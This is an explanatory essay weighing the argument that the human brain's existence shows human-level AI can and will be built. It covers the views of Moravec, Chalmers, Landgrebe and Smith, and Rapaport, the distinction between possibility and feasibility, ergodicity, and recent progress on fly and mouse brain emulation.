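# Does human intelligence imply that humanity will eventually build human-level AI?

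## The argument, its terms and its steps

Human-level AI is an artificial, non-biological system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people do. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). One of the most common arguments that humanity will eventually build it starts from the human brain, which is both physical and intelligent. According to this argument, if matter can be intelligent in that form, it can be intelligent in others, and people will eventually work out how to make one.

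In its short form, the argument is that humans exist, so human-level AI can be built, so it will be built. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of it in a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. He said the brain is a biological computer and asked why a digital computer couldn't do the same things. He then went directly to predicting that AI will do everything people can do.

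"We exist" is an observation about nature. "It can be done" treats two claims as one, that nature permits an artificial counterpart and that humans are able to build it. "It will be done" is a forecast about what people will want and how long their civilisation will last. Someone could be certain that the brain is a machine and still not know whether anyone will work out how to design another one, or pay for it.

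### Where the argument comes from

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, traced the hope of duplicating thought to the late 1940s, when the first modern computers led John von Neumann and Alan Turing to think that people might soon understand thinking well enough to reproduce it (*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, 1976). Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) is the earliest statement of the argument from existing brains that later authors usually cite. In it he surveyed octopuses, crows, dolphins and elephants, and pointed out that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs. He concluded that these examples "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared AI to flight before the aeroplane, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that flight was possible. He thought AI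 was held back by a lack of computing power. He estimated that the machines of the day were a factor of a million behind intelligent nervous systems, and thought that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

Within the month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputed that computing power was what AI lacked. It argued that the ideas then current in AI were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence, even with a thousand times more power than Moravec thought necessary. The memo expressed the same general optimism as Moravec, and even claimed that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. Both sides therefore thought human-level AI was possible, but they disagreed about what was missing.

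The philosopher David Chalmers later put the reasoning into numbered premises, so that opponents could see which claim they had to deny and what would follow from denying it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) offered two routes to human-level AI, one through simulating the brain's processes and one through the fact that evolution had already produced such intelligence without foresight. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) traced the evolutionary version back through Moravec's books to the 1976 essay. They found that its supporters had relied on an unstated premise that engineers would not find it extremely difficult to do what evolution had done. They noted that support for this premise has to come from somewhere other than evolution. In *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), the research group AI Impacts further distinguished between what physics allows,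 what people can bring about on purpose, and what they will in fact create.

### What counts as human-level

Human-level intelligence is the ability to do virtually any cognitive task as well as people do, judged by performance and not by consciousness. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts the many other definitions by the choices behind them and argues that each choice depends on what its makers value. OpenAI's charter, for instance, refers to economically valuable work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. Some researchers require human-like inner processes, while others look only at results. Defining intelligence by performance on cognitive tasks requires neither physical skills nor human-like inner processes, so the argument's conclusion is easier to reach than it would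 be under some of the other definitions.

The definition of human-level AI can decide whether the question is still open. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argued that by reasonable standards generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replied that success on benchmarks, which test particular abilities under controlled conditions, does not entail general intelligence. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret a phrase like "virtually any task".

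"As well as people do" also needs care, because people differ. If it means as well as the best human at each task, then no single brain is an example of human-level intelligence. A surgeon's brain shows that one brain can hold surgical skill, and a translator's brain shows the same for translation, but neither shows that one object of that size and cost could hold both skills, let alone every other. AI Impacts illustrated the problem by supposing that each brain could store only the knowledge that a single career requires. A machine able to take up any career would then need much more storage than a brain has, and might cost more to build and run.

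AI Impacts answers by taking the whole human population as the example. Together, all human brains can do any task as well as the most proficient person does it. AI Impacts charges each task only for the labour of the person who does it, and spreads the upkeep of everyone else over all the other tasks they do. Otherwise, the cost of translating one contract would include keeping billions of people alive. Counted this way, the population is a working system that performs at the level of the best human and does each additional task at the cost of human labour.

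Counting the skills of the whole human population seems fair if machines are counted the same way, and AI Impacts does this by defining its target as a *set* of AI systems that together reach human-level performance. A thousand specialised programs would qualify, just as a thousand specialised people do. But the population's combined skills don't show that one compact machine could have them all using only the resources of one brain, so anyone who means that by human-level AI needs a further argument. A lower bar avoids this problem. Chalmers requires only a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and an ordinary brain is an example of that.

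Shulman and Bostrom defined human-level AI as matching *or exceeding* people in virtually all domains. They thought a machine was unlikely to be exactly at the human level in everything unless it closely copied a human brain, since software already exceeded people in many fields when they wrote. The first system to reach the human level in its weakest subject will probably be far above it in others.

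People may also be less general than the phrase "general intelligence" implies. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argued that human-level AI and AGI are different for this reason. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and people fail that test. No unaided person can reconstruct a face from a recording of speech or recover a password from the sound of typing, though narrow programs have done both. He also quotes a thought experiment from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the million or so nerve fibres that run from each of an infant's eyes to the brain and reconnects them in a fixed but random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the wiring of the visual cortex is largely local and depends on which fibres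 lie next to each other.

LeCun has since taken the point further. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, calls AGI a flawed concept and argues that the field should aim for superhuman specialists that adapt quickly. According to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has answered such arguments by saying that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he grants that any finite system must be specialised to some degree, but holds that the brain can still learn almost anything.

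The argument from human existence doesn't require settling how to define AGI. Human brains are evidence only that what they do is possible. If AGI means the ability to learn everything learnable, humans are not an example of it, so their existence gives no reason to think it possible. If AGI means human-level intelligence, humans plainly are an example. Yampolskiy's distinction therefore limits the argument to human-level intelligence, but does not undermine it there.

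### Possible and feasible

An existence proof shows that a kind of thing is possible by pointing to an actual case of it. Hassabis calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" for general intelligence. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), Moravec explained the value of such a proof by contrasting intelligence with fusion power. Nature offers no example of small-scale controlled fusion, so for all anyone knew at the time, it might have been astronomically difficult or impossible. Intelligence, however, demonstrably arises in a few kilos of matter using very little energy.

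An existence proof shows that something is physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature allow it, but not that it is feasible, meaning that people could achieve it on purpose with resources they could come to have. AI Impacts gives the example of Niagara Falls. A waterfall whose water moves exactly as Niagara's did over the last ten minutes is possible, because Niagara has just been one. But people may never be able to make a second. Nobody can turn "Niagara ten minutes ago" into a list of where each bit of water was, and even with a fairly detailed list, tiny errors would soon make the copy diverge from the original.

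AI Impacts judges that neither difficulty appears to affect the creation of intelligence, so that possibility strongly suggests feasibility. This looks right for the second difficulty, because the Niagara task demands one exact arrangement of water, whereas any arrangement of parts that performs well enough would count as human-level AI, and small deviations need not matter. The first difficulty is harder to dismiss, and a footnote on the same page gives a troubling example, the hash function, which turns any input into a short, scrambled-looking output. Computing the output is easy, but for a well-designed function, finding an input that produces a given output is intractable, meaning that it is solvable in principle but requires resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to have them. Knowing that an answer exists and being able to recognise it at once do not help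 to find it. Human brains show that at least one design for intelligence exists, but this alone does not rule out that searching for another is like searching for a hash input.

### The five steps

With these distinctions in place, the short argument becomes five premises and a conclusion.

1. *Human-level intelligence exists in physical systems.* Anyone who rejects this has to believe that something non-physical does part of the brain's thinking.
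2. *An artificial system could have it.* To deny this is to hold that living brains do something that no made object could do, whatever its materials and design.
3. *People can find and make such a system.* The doubter grants that the machine is possible but expects the design, or the resources it needs, to stay out of human reach however long people try.
4. *If they can, they will at some time choose to.* Rejecting this means expecting that everyone who ever has the ability will hold back, or that others will stop them, for good.
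5. *The capacity for research lasts, or recovers, long enough.* Otherwise extinction or collapse comes first, and no later society finishes the work.

Therefore, humanity will eventually build human-level AI.

Steps 3 to 5 alone entail the conclusion. If people can make such a system, will choose to once they are able, and last long enough to do it, then they will make it. Steps 1 and 2 are reasons for believing step 3. Human intelligence is direct evidence for step 1 and indirect evidence for steps 2 and 3, but it has almost no bearing on steps 4 and 5, which concern motives and survival. Chalmers allows for this by concluding that there will be AI "absent defeaters", his term for whatever stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a disaster or a decision not to.

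How confident anyone should be in the conclusion also depends on the number of steps. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 90 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). The figures are only illustrative, but they show how someone can find every step convincing and still have real doubts about the whole argument.

### "Ever" is not "soon"

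None of the five steps contains a date, but their defenders usually add one, as Moravec did early on with "in short order." In 1988 he forecast that robots would match human intelligence in forty years. When the questioner in the 1998 interview pointed out that he still put it forty years away, he replied that the path was clear and that vigorous young developers might need less than thirty. Chalmers lists other forecasts, including the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction of an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000. Chalmers stipulated that "before long" meant within centuries. He gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100 and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

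A missed date shows that the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is out of reach. Still, Chalmers accepted that the long run of failed predictions in AI, many of them reasonable at the time, should lead researchers to revise their beliefs. If a problem keeps turning out harder than expected, it becomes slightly more likely that the problem is too hard to solve at all, which counts against step 3.

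A single success would prove the claim that humanity will eventually build human-level AI, but no period of failure could disprove it while people are still able to try. The claim is therefore much safer than any forecast of when it will happen. It is also less useful for planning, because it would be true whether the wait is ten years or ten thousand.

Public arguments that seem to be about whether AGI will ever be built are often about something else. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis expected human-level AGI in five to ten years, while LeCun said that researchers would never reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone. LeCun's claim is about one method. His own company is working on another, in which systems learn from video how the physical world behaves, and he called that approach the next AI revolution.

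### Whether the brain is a physical system

Most of the dispute is about the later steps, but the first also has serious opponents. The case for it is that, as far as biologists and physicists can tell, the brain, like every other organ, is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to natural laws. This is all Chalmers means by calling the brain a machine, and it does not commit him to the view that the brain works like a desktop computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, denies that the brain runs an ordinary algorithm but thinks it relies on quantum processes, which are physical. His objection is therefore to step 2, not step 1.

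The view that does threaten step 1 is a strong form of dualism, which Chalmers associates with Descartes. It holds that some aspects of the mind are non-physical and that they substantially affect what the brain and body do. The objection requires both claims. A dualist who thinks that conscious experience is non-physical but makes no difference to behaviour can accept step 1, since human-level intelligence is defined by performance. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation of a person's behaviour might lack a mind, but this does not threaten step 1 under that definition, because the imitation would still do the tasks.

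If the strong dualist is right, human beings are not an example of matter alone doing everything that human intelligence does, and the existence proof fails at the start. That would not rule out human-level AI, because people might find a way to imitate or create the non-physical part as well, though Chalmers thinks this is far from obvious. His main reply is that strong dualism implies that somewhere in the brain events take a course that physical causes alone would not produce, and he sees little evidence of that. The reply carries some extra weight because Chalmers is sympathetic to dualism about consciousness. He does not call the question closed, because so little is known about the brain and consciousness. That caution seems right, since step 1 is very probably true but evidence could in principle overturn it.

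### Reproduction

In a sense, people have always created human-level intelligence by having children. Chalmers calls biological reproduction the currently standard method. This seems to prove step 3 quickly, since it shows that human brains are both physically possible and feasible for humans to make.

Parents can produce a brain without knowing how it works. Its design is inherited and it forms through biological growth, so the parents' success is no evidence that anyone could specify a mind or build one by other means. AI Impacts similarly says that the human creation of human brains does not obviously imply that people can intentionally create human-level intelligence in something that isn't a human brain. Reproduction does show that a system with human-level intelligence can be assembled without exotic materials or enormous energy. It doesn't show whether that intelligence depends on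 brain tissue, because every such system it has produced is made of the same tissue.

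## Whether a computer can do what a brain does

Reproduction makes intelligence only out of brain tissue. Step 2 is the claim that an artificial system could have it too, and the most direct argument for that claim is that a computer could run a copy of a brain. Chalmers sets out this emulation argument in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
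3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

He concludes that there will be human-level AI unless something prevents it. He uses "emulation" to mean simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour.

The premise that the brain is a machine restates step 1, and the same evidence supports it. Chalmers argues that we can emulate this machine because a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and doing so is enough to emulate any machine. He adds that people keep getting better at simulating biological systems, and he sees no sign of a limit. The last premise, that such an emulation would have human-level intelligence, is close to true by definition. An emulation behaves roughly as a person does, which is enough if performance is the test of intelligence.

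The premise about capacity is a stronger claim than step 2. A computer running the right program might match a brain even if nobody ever writes that program. Step 3 covers whether anyone will. Several objections below begin as claims about what computers could do but end as claims about what programmers could find out.

When Chalmers later replied to his critics, he made emulation his main argument for human-level AI and used the evolutionary argument as support. One attraction of emulation is that someone could copy a brain by brute force without understanding it, then learn how it thinks by experimenting on the copy. He guessed that people would be able to build good simulations of brain cells and their connections by the end of this century, that simulating the remaining structure inside neurons might take another century, and that simulating the body and its surroundings might take one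 more. He admitted that these estimates were not scientific.

### From Turing machines to physics

The usual argument that a computer could simulate a brain starts with the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached independently in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with unlimited memory that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a finite list of rules. The thesis is that such a machine can compute anything an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, stress that this is a claim about mathematical procedures. It applies to brains only if thinking is such a procedure, which many critics deny.

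In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle about physical objects, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system (roughly, anything someone could experiment on). Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

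The argument about brains then takes only a few lines. A brain is a finite physical system, and physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time *t* according to the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where *H*, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's total energy and ħ is a constant of nature. Given *H* and the starting state, a universal quantum computer can calculate the later states to any desired precision. Nothing in principle therefore stops a computer from simulating a brain, including whatever it is in the brain that produces intelligent behaviour.

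This argument doesn't require the brain to work like a computer, just as simulating the weather doesn't require the atmosphere to do arithmetic. Its conclusion is also stronger than Chalmers needs, since he asks only for approximately the right behaviour. An ordinary computer can approximate the same calculation, though the time and memory required can grow far faster than the size of the system.

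### Thought without algorithms or rules

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that no machine can match the human mind. Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. According to Lucas, a machine that reasons by such rules can't prove the statement that Gödel's method constructs for it, while a human mathematician can see that the statement is true. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the machine's rules are consistent, and nobody is in a position to know that about rules as complicated as the ones a brain might embody. Chalmers thinks that all arguments of this kind fail.

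Penrose uses a similar argument to support his view that the brain relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes. Chalmers answers that human-level AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If the brain uses such processes, engineers could build devices that use them too.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord claimed that people can do things no Turing machine can, while the resources available for building AI never rise above the Turing level. Chalmers replied that there is little reason to think people exceed that level, and that if some natural process does allow this, AI builders could use it too. He added that a program able to manipulate physical materials might direct the assembly of a machine that can compute things the program itself cannot.

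These replies save step 2, but if Penrose is right, Deutsch's principle can't support it. The principle would be false, because nature would contain processes that no universal computer can simulate. Human-level AI would then require a new kind of device, and better programs for existing computers might never be enough.

Hubert Dreyfus made a narrower objection in 1972, when most AI researchers were writing explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He argued that human thought does not follow such rules. As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might still be a mechanism that relies on "subsymbolic" processes, such as those in networks of simple connected units. A computer can run such a network without explicit rules about chess or grammar, and today's leading AI systems are networks of this kind. Dreyfus's argument was therefore a good reason to doubt the rule-writing approach,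 but not step 2.

Searle objects that simulating a mind does not produce one. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rulebook. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he does not understand the questions or his answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Chalmers disagrees. He believes that a system that duplicated the brain's internal computational structure would also have a mind. But he sets the dispute aside because behaviour is what matters here, and a machine that gave apparently superintelligent answers would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

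Searle's slogan is more convincing for storms than for adding machines, because a simulated storm gets nobody wet, while a simulated adding machine still adds numbers. Rapaport (2023) makes the same distinction in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, where he argues that emulating an information process can amount to carrying it out. Cognitive tasks such as translating a contract or finding a proof are like adding because their results are information.

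Other critics objected that computers would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that builders could give an AI a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate a person's surroundings along with the brain. That would take more computing power, but it raises no new objection in principle.

### Complex systems and the coin-toss wager

Landgrebe and Smith, who have made the most elaborate recent case that AGI is impossible, accept that the brain is purely a physical system but hold that no machine will ever match it. In an early version of their argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) claimed that nobody could ever model open-ended human dialogue mathematically, partly because no body of data could cover its endless variety and partly because speakers leave so much of what they mean unsaid. They also said that no machine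 came close to imitating dialogue, a claim that later chatbots have made hard to maintain.

By 2026 the argument had become more general. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can describe, from complex systems. A complex system keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium, responds differently in different contexts and has no fixed space of possible states. They count every organism as a complex system. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. They argue that if nobody can construct an adequate model of human cognition, no computer can reproduce it, however fast.

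The formal core of their case is ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if averaging one example over a long enough time gives the same result as averaging many examples at once. They illustrate this with a bottle of water at perfect rest. Over time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so a long enough record of one molecule would describe them all. This is no longer true if the bottle is heated or shaken.

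They borrow a clearer example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The two factors average 1.05, so the bet appears to gain 5 per cent a round. If the gambler starts with $100 and plays twice, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, which matches 5 per cent growth a round, but three of the four are losses. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler's wealth is multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.949, each round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

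The gap widens as play goes on. After 100 rounds the average over all possible gamblers is about $13,150, but a gambler with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 52 cents. A few very lucky players pull up the average while almost everyone else goes broke, so the average is a very poor guide to what will happen to any one gambler.

Landgrebe and Smith see the same danger in machine learning. A learning program adjusts its model to make few errors on training examples. A low error rate on those examples reliably predicts later performance only if the later examples come from the same statistical distribution. They hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps shifting and no sample of the past is ever adequate.

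The wager explains non-ergodicity well, but it also shows that non-ergodicity alone does not rule out simulation. Two numbers and a coin completely describe the gambler's wealth, and a short program can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is too simple to carry over to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on the further claim that complex systems lack the recurring patterns that a model could capture.

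People face the same difficulty, since a brain also learns from a limited past and has to act in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith agree that it succeeds, and they even define intelligence as responding suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation. By their own account, then, at least one kind of physical system can do this. They think no artefact could, because its makers would first need a mathematical model of what the brain does.

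### Their objections to simulation

Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections to the argument from Deutsch's principle. One is that the principle is an unproved conjecture, and that physics has accurate models only of artificial or highly idealised situations, with small exceptions. They are right that it is a conjecture, and anyone who relies on it should be less certain as a result. But rejecting it doesn't require rejecting step 2. If brains use physics that no universal computer can simulate, an artificial system might use it too, as Chalmers answered Penrose.

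Landgrebe and Smith's main objection is that nobody has the model, or could make the measurements, needed to use the formula for U(t). A programmer would need the Hamiltonian and the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy. Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that they don't regard the dynamics as uncomputable once known, and they accept that the brain could be simulable in principle without contradicting their position.

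This concession leaves step 2 intact. The objection now applies to step 3, as do the arguments that the search for a design is intractable, some of which are presented as mathematical proofs. This part of Landgrebe and Smith's case supports only the conclusion that people can't obtain the model they would need, which is weaker than their claim that AGI is mathematically impossible.

The figure of 10²⁶ particles also overstates what a computer would have to reproduce. A brain's exact state changes from moment to moment, and considerably over a night's sleep, but the person who wakes up can still do arithmetic, so intelligence can't depend on one exact arrangement of particles. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, and they point out that a small disturbance such as intoxication can impair it. Some details of the brain's state therefore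 matter, and only experiments can establish which.

They also object that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This is true, but it is equally true of a person. A translator can't forecast next year's politics, and an exact simulation of her brain couldn't either. To match her at translation, the simulation would only need to translate as well as she does.

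A separate argument for step 2 comes from neural networks. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as anyone likes. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can therefore produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem guarantees only that the network exists and gives no assurance that training on finite data will find it. They add that it applies to fixed functions, while the living world keeps changing. The point about training seems right, but it again concerns step 3, and they themselves conclude that the capacity of networks to represent functions is not the bottleneck. The point about fixed functions is less convincing, because the input could include everything a person has experienced so far, which over a human life is a finite amount.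 (Their paper also disputes the evidence from AI benchmarks, which is a separate matter.)

### Whose brain?

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, reviewed the book in which Landgrebe and Smith set out their case. His review came out three years before their 2026 paper, but his main criticism still applies. He says "cannot" may mean that people currently know no mathematics for modelling complex systems, or that no such mathematics is possible. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first.

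Rapaport's standard for the stronger claim is Turing's proof about the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they offer no comparable proof about complex systems. They survey known methods, find them inadequate, and appeal to the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue that there will be no sufficient revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. He also notes that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic and expressly rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

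In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith still wrote that they did not think the human mind could create the mathematics required. They may be right, but this is an unproven prediction about future mathematicians.

Rapaport also questions the book's premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. There is no generic brain, so the software would have to emulate a particular person's. Rapaport's colleague Stuart Shapiro observed that human-level intelligence covers a range, and that an AGI only has to fall within it. No two people have identical brains, and a person doesn't need a brain modeled on someone else's to be intelligent.

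An artificial system could therefore do the same tasks by a different method, and could do them imperfectly, as people do. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars with the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, a standard human drivers have never met. Rapaport argues that people get by on partial models of the world, ignoring most of what is around them, and that an AI might have to do the same to act at all. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith's examples of systems that can't be fully analyzed mathematically include steam engines and computers, which people have built.

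Rapaport has the stronger argument about whether human-level AI is impossible, because ruling out one route doesn't rule out every route. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who conclude that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. But he doesn't identify a route that works. He says that a partial model *may* be enough for human-level performance, and it remains open whether people can find such a model.

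### The double pendulum

Some critics of the existence proof argue that the existence of one thing doesn't show that a different kind of thing is possible. They say the existence of human brains doesn't settle whether anyone could grow a brain in a vat, let alone whether a computer running software could be intelligent. They add that computers can't perfectly simulate even far simpler things, such as a double pendulum.

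The complaint is logically correct, because "we exist, so it can be done" leaves out a premise. Brains prove that brains are possible, but extending that conclusion to computers requires assuming, for example, that intelligence depends on how the brain's parts interact and that other materials could support the same interactions. The success of ordinary physics and chemistry in explaining nerve cells is good evidence for that premise, and Deutsch's principle would support it if true.

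The argument from the double pendulum is weaker. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists have short equations for its motion, but the motion is chaotic, so two double pendulums released from almost the same position will eventually move quite differently. No computer can therefore predict exactly where a real double pendulum will be after it has swung for long enough.

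Yet anyone with two rods and two hinges can make another double pendulum. A computer can also simulate one that swings in a typical way, even though its path soon departs from that of any actual pendulum. Predicting what a particular system will do can be far harder than building another system of the same kind, and human-level AI requires only the latter. If an emulation of someone's brain chose a different word than she would have, it would have failed to predict her, but it might still hold a conversation as well as she does.

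Forecasting the world is also different from acting well in it. *You can't predict a game of pinball* puts the limit of prediction at about 12 bounces, but acknowledges that pinball is not entirely a game of chance and that some people get much better at it than others. So people can play well without predicting the whole game.

### How far brain emulation has come

The emulation argument would be stronger if someone had emulated a brain, even a small one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed progress in five species in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). They count a model as an emulation only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. They would call a language model trained on someone's diary a simulation, because it might imitate the writer's style convincingly but, if asked about a childhood memory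 that the diary didn't mention, would probably make one up.

Copying the causes requires both a map of which neurons connect to which, called a connectome, and recordings of what the neurons do in a living animal. The table shows the state of this data as Zanichelli and colleagues found it in late 2025.

| Animal | Wiring map | Largest recordings | What models had reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half of the neurons | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
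| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Eye control and responses to moving scenes |
| Fruit fly | Complete for the female brain and the male nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons | Pieces of cortex, with inferred wiring |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny regions, in patients | Brain-sized networks, as feasibility tests |

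No research team had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and no model scored highly on all the features that Zanichelli and colleagues rated. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its first wiring diagram in 1986, but forty years later no one has completely emulated it.

Progress has been fastest in the fruit fly. A map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, appeared in 2024, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. In June 2026 another team published a map that joined an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord (SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). The finished map of a male fly's central nervous system followed in September, with 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even though AI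 helped trace the cells, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

A connectome, or wiring map of a brain, gives the number of connections between neurons, but omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain that filled these gaps with simple assumptions. They gave every neuron identical properties, so that each one added up its inputs and fired when the total crossed a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses in the map by a single constant, found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly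 needs to start feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected this model to a simulated body, which walked, rubbed its front feet together and drank. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for the new part, its connection to the body. After the release of the male map, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find, and most did not really run from sensation through the connectome to movement. The maker of one game-playing fly said the fly had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concluded that nobody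 had uploaded a fly, and that getting the full loop to work in an intact connectome was still a research problem.

Size is no longer the main obstacle to simulating mammal brains. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The builders used databases of cell types and connections, not a complete map of one mouse's brain. A German team has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in the human cerebral cortex. But in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny's warning that a simulation does not reproduce the brain just because it is the same size.

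These large models lack data, though part of that shortage may be temporary. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for people to check the tracing. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy, coloured protein labels that tell neurons apart, and AI that checks the tracing. Recording neural activity is harder because researchers have to do it while the brain is working, whereas they can slice and scan a dead brain for as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to rule out recording every neuron of a mammal for the foreseeable future. They propose studying worms, fish and flies to learn how to work out what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, then applying the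 result to larger brains.

Whether that will work depends on how much biological detail a model needs to reproduce a brain's behaviour, which nobody yet knows. Shiu's fly model is modest evidence that a model may need less than Landgrebe and Smith suppose, because Shiu's got the fly's feeding circuits right with simulated neurons far simpler than real ones. But a fly's feeding depends largely on fixed wiring. Mineault notes that learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does, so a method that works for the fly may not work for a human brain.

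## Whether people can find a design that works

Copying a brain is one way to get a design for human-level AI, but step 3 of the argument requires only that people can find and build some design that works, whether or not it resembles a brain. The human brain is a working example, but it is not obvious how much that helps anyone who wants to build something different.

### Why a possible thing can stay out of reach

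In the two examples from AI Impacts, recreating Niagara Falls would be hard both to plan and to carry out. Recovering the input to a hash function is hard only to plan, because anyone who knew the input could type it in.

Finding a design for intelligence is harder than carrying it out. Manufacturers already produce chips with billions of working parts, and anyone can copy a program exactly, so carrying out a design is unlikely to be what stops people.

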